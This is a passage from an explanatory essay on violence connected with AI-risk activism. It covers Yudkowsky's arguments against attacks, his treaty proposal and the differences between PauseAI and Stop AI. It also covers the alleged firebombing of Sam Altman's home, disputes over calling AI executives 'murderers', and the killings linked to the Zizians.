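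Yudkowsky's main argument against violence is that it would not work. He says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, the company would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher is essential, in his view, because another would make the same discovery a few months later. He argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research wouldn't save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't treat the cancer however certain you were of the diagnosis.

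A commenter thought the comparison would not persuade the people who most needed it. Someone who attacks Altman presumably believes that he is speeding up the AI race, so a fairer comparison would be with a father who bombs nuclear power stations because he associates them with cancer. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into slowing down. Yudkowsky's point about replacement doesn't fully answer this, since the replacements could be frightened too. But frightened executives can also hire guards, work in secret and ask the government for protection, none of which slows AI down.

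Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, made the general point that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." If a plan does more harm than good in expectation, higher stakes increase the expected harm. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount because the public turns against the attacker's cause. One hundredth of a point is equivalent to 800,000 lives, so the expected loss from the attack is 72,000 lives. If ten times as many lives were at stake, the expected loss would be 720,000.

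The figures are invented, and someone who thinks an attack would help more than it hurts will get the opposite result. The evidence on that question is reasonably good but not conclusive. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in states with functioning police. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't, but only 40 per cent confident that violent ones do active harm. Others objected that researchers are reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence, and that movements which win by violence later play it down. They mentioned the American Revolution, but that was a war fought by an organised population, so it is a poor guide to what one man can achieve with a petrol bomb.

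The moral reply and the practical one support each other. Someone who relies only on the practical one has to recalculate whenever the facts change, and may be ill or desperate at the time. Moreno-Gama himself made the practical argument in January, when he said that one person wouldn't make much of a dent. If the prosecutors are right, he later decided to recruit more people. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that the plan would fail with more people too, but recruiting them can seem to answer an argument about numbers, whereas it has no bearing on a flat refusal to kill.

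### A treaty and a lone attacker

Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty that would keep the specialised chips that run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He wants countries to use force if necessary to enforce it. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics have treated this as a call for violence ever since, sometimes citing invented quotations about bombing or nuking data centres.

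Yudkowsky's defence is that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A taxpayer knows paying the tax keeps the police away. Laws can still be unjust, he says, but people can learn the rules and stay out of trouble. They can't keep themselves safe that way when any stranger might decide they deserve to die. Most people therefore feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for attacks in the street. A law can also apply everywhere, which he thinks any solution must do, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people in Texas.

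The two also differ in who makes the decision. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, legislatures would usually have to approve it, and opponents could argue against it in the meantime, so one person's mistaken estimate isn't enough to bring it about. An attacker acts at once on his own estimate on behalf of everybody else, including the many people who share his fears and think he is making things worse. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which can harm a group of thousands even if all but one of them have sound judgement.

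A commenter on the post agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to legitimacy was that the king had broken the rules. Some governments now punish people as capriciously as any mob. The commenter added that we shouldn't expect, or even hope, that people with no other recourse will refrain from defending themselves against someone who seems to be trying to kill them. This is a serious point about tyrannies, but it applies poorly to the United States in 2026, where opponents of AI could vote, sue and demonstrate, and senators were soon drafting bills to regulate or halt it.

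Lawful force can also be reckless. Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, builds an unsupervised data centre with stolen chips. He would have the United States and China warn it clearly and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike. If he is wrong, enforcing the treaty could kill millions. But his proposal is public, so governments can reject it because of that risk before anyone acts on it.

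### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two protest groups had to explain their connection to Moreno-Gama. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces both to the same small movement. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt the development of what it considers dangerous frontier AI. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law as civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

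| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main methods | Authorised demonstrations, petitions, lobbying and public education | Protests at AI companies' offices, including civil disobedience |
| Breaking the law | Rejects it | Has accepted it if nobody gets hurt |
| Violence | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Contact with Moreno-Gama | He posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years and received one warning | He asked on its public forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and left after a firm yes |

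Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which is lawful and mainly endangers the striker. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Someone who breaks the law openly in this way and accepts the punishment puts pressure on other people but leaves the decision about AI to them. They can ignore him, and he does nothing irreversible. Even with the unilateralist's curse in mind, this kind of civil disobedience is fairly safe for one person to try, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

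Kirchner's case is more worrying. He allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, then disappeared. In November 2025 callers told police he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He was still missing the following April. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. Elmore could claim that these events justified her strictness, though they involve only one man, and the other founder, who broke the law more often, is not known to have threatened anybody.

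Each group's acts also affect the other's reputation, because few outsiders can tell two organisations with such similar names apart. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened, and she then had to answer questions about the attack while doing that work. PauseAI's refusal to break the law is partly a way of protecting everyone who campaigns on the issue, since Stop AI's tactics harm other campaigners too when they go wrong.

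Both groups argue that they make violence less likely by giving frightened people something else to do. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Moreno-Gama's case is awkward for this argument, because he found both groups but took part in neither's campaigns. He may be an exception, but nobody can count how many people a march or petition has kept from violence.

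His contacts also show how hard it is to spot an attacker beforehand. PauseAI's moderators had seen one message they thought ambiguous. He wrote on its server in December 2025 that "it's time to actually act", which could have meant writing to a senator. Stop AI's moderators knew that he had asked about violence, and Longview's reporters had the message about killing chief executives. Each group had only part of the evidence, and moderators of large forums see many alarming remarks that lead to nothing.

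### Words such as "murderer"

After the attack, advocates argued among themselves about language. Mowshowitz asked them to stop calling people at AI companies "murderers" or "evil", even when they believed it was accurate, and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He said that people who think building superintelligence will kill everyone should still say so, and may give the probability, because this is a claim about cause and effect and does not assign guilt as "mass murderer" does.

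The advocates who use such words can reply that they are only being consistent, because they are describing an executive who believes that his product has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and builds it anyway. But "murderer" implies an intention to kill that these executives don't have. The word also helps with the critics' second step. Most people think that anyone may use force to stop a murder in progress, so a listener who takes the word literally already has a justification for violence, while one who hears that AI is likely to cause extinction still has to work out what would prevent it. Mowshowitz adds that some supporters of faster AI use the same word for people who would delay it, because AI might cure diseases.

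Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported similar accusations from several Silicon Valley figures. Moreno-Gama said that Yudkowsky's arguments had persuaded him, which gives this view some support. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against treating people who want regulation like people who want to destroy machines. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

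Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and he has done so repeatedly. But he won't stop describing the danger just because a disturbed person might react badly. If the danger is real, silence could lead to everyone's death, and if it isn't, people need open argument to find that out. He is right to keep giving the warning, but that doesn't justify every way of phrasing it, and advocates lose very little by giving up a word like "murderer".

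### The Zizians

The other violent case that people associate with rationalists has much less to do with AI. Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz and had come to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk. LaSota attended events held by the Center for Applied Rationality and then turned against it. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who had worn masks and blocked the entrance to a retreat held by the center's former students.

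Six people have since died in incidents that investigators or reporters have connected with the group:

- In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was in a dispute with several of LaSota's associates over unpaid rent. Prosecutors say that tenants attacked him with a sword and knives. He lost an eye, and he shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian.
- On 31 December 2022 somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter, an associate of LaSota, has denied killing them.
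- In January 2025 somebody stabbed Lind to death before he could testify against his former tenants. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder and allege that he wanted to silence a witness.
- Three days later a traffic stop in Vermont became a gunfight that killed a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and Felix Bauckholt, who was in the car. Federal prosecutors charged the other occupant, Teresa Youngblut, with Maland's murder. Youngblut pleaded not guilty.

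Court records show some links between these events. Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence together, and prosecutors traced guns found in Vermont to a buyer whom Pennsylvania police wanted to question about the Zajkos' deaths. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025. The charges that followed that year were for trespassing and for gun and drug offences, and none related to the killings.

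The links to rationalist ideas are real, but they explain less than many headlines suggested. LaSota wrote at length about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky and others had argued that an agent should sometimes choose as if other people could predict its decision. Someone known never to give in to blackmail, for example, will receive fewer threats. LaSota went much further and thought that a person should never back down from any kind of coercion. The original argument depends on the other side knowing about this policy and being deterred by it. A landlord who wants his rent or an officer who stops a car doesn't know about it, so the policy can't deter them and refusing to back down only leads to a fight.

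The idea that this reasoning led to any of the deaths is conjecture. Prosecutors have described more ordinary motives in Lind's case, first an eviction and then the prospect of a witness's testimony, and their charges don't depend on anyone's philosophy. LaSota's followers also cared at least as much about the treatment of animals as about AI. They had broken with the rationalist community, which had barred them from its events and published warnings about them. They resemble Harry in refusing to accept anyone else's authority, but LaSota's opinions carried enormous weight in their small circle.

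### Judging an ideal by its worst cases

A handful of cases is enough to show that a person can take Yudkowsky's arguments about extinction seriously, ignore everything he has written against violence, and end up charged with attempted murder. It isn't enough to show how often this happens, or whether the person would have attacked somebody anyway because of some other idea. Moreno-Gama said that arguments about AI had persuaded him, and did not mention heroic responsibility.

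If one person in 50,000 would commit such an attack for some reason, and a certain ideal doubled that risk, the chance of at least one attacker among 10,000 people who hold the ideal would rise from 18 to 33 per cent. One attack is therefore weak evidence that the ideal is dangerous, and the absence of attacks is even weaker evidence that it is not. Testing whether the ideal matters would require comparing its holders with people of similar age, isolation and mental health who believe something else. Mowshowitz points out that violence against public figures in America has become more common across the political spectrum, which a theory about AI can't explain. The most alarming reactions he found to the firebombing came from members of the public on Instagram, who cheered it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

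Reporters also look into the beliefs of people who commit crimes and seldom write about the thousands who read the same essays and then joined a march. That makes ideals look more dangerous than they are. But one successful attack could kill several people and discredit a cause for years, so a community doesn't need proof that its ideals cause violence before it takes easy precautions. PauseAI's warning to Moreno-Gama and Stop AI's blunt answer to his question were such precautions. Neither stopped him, though both groups could show afterwards that they had told him no.
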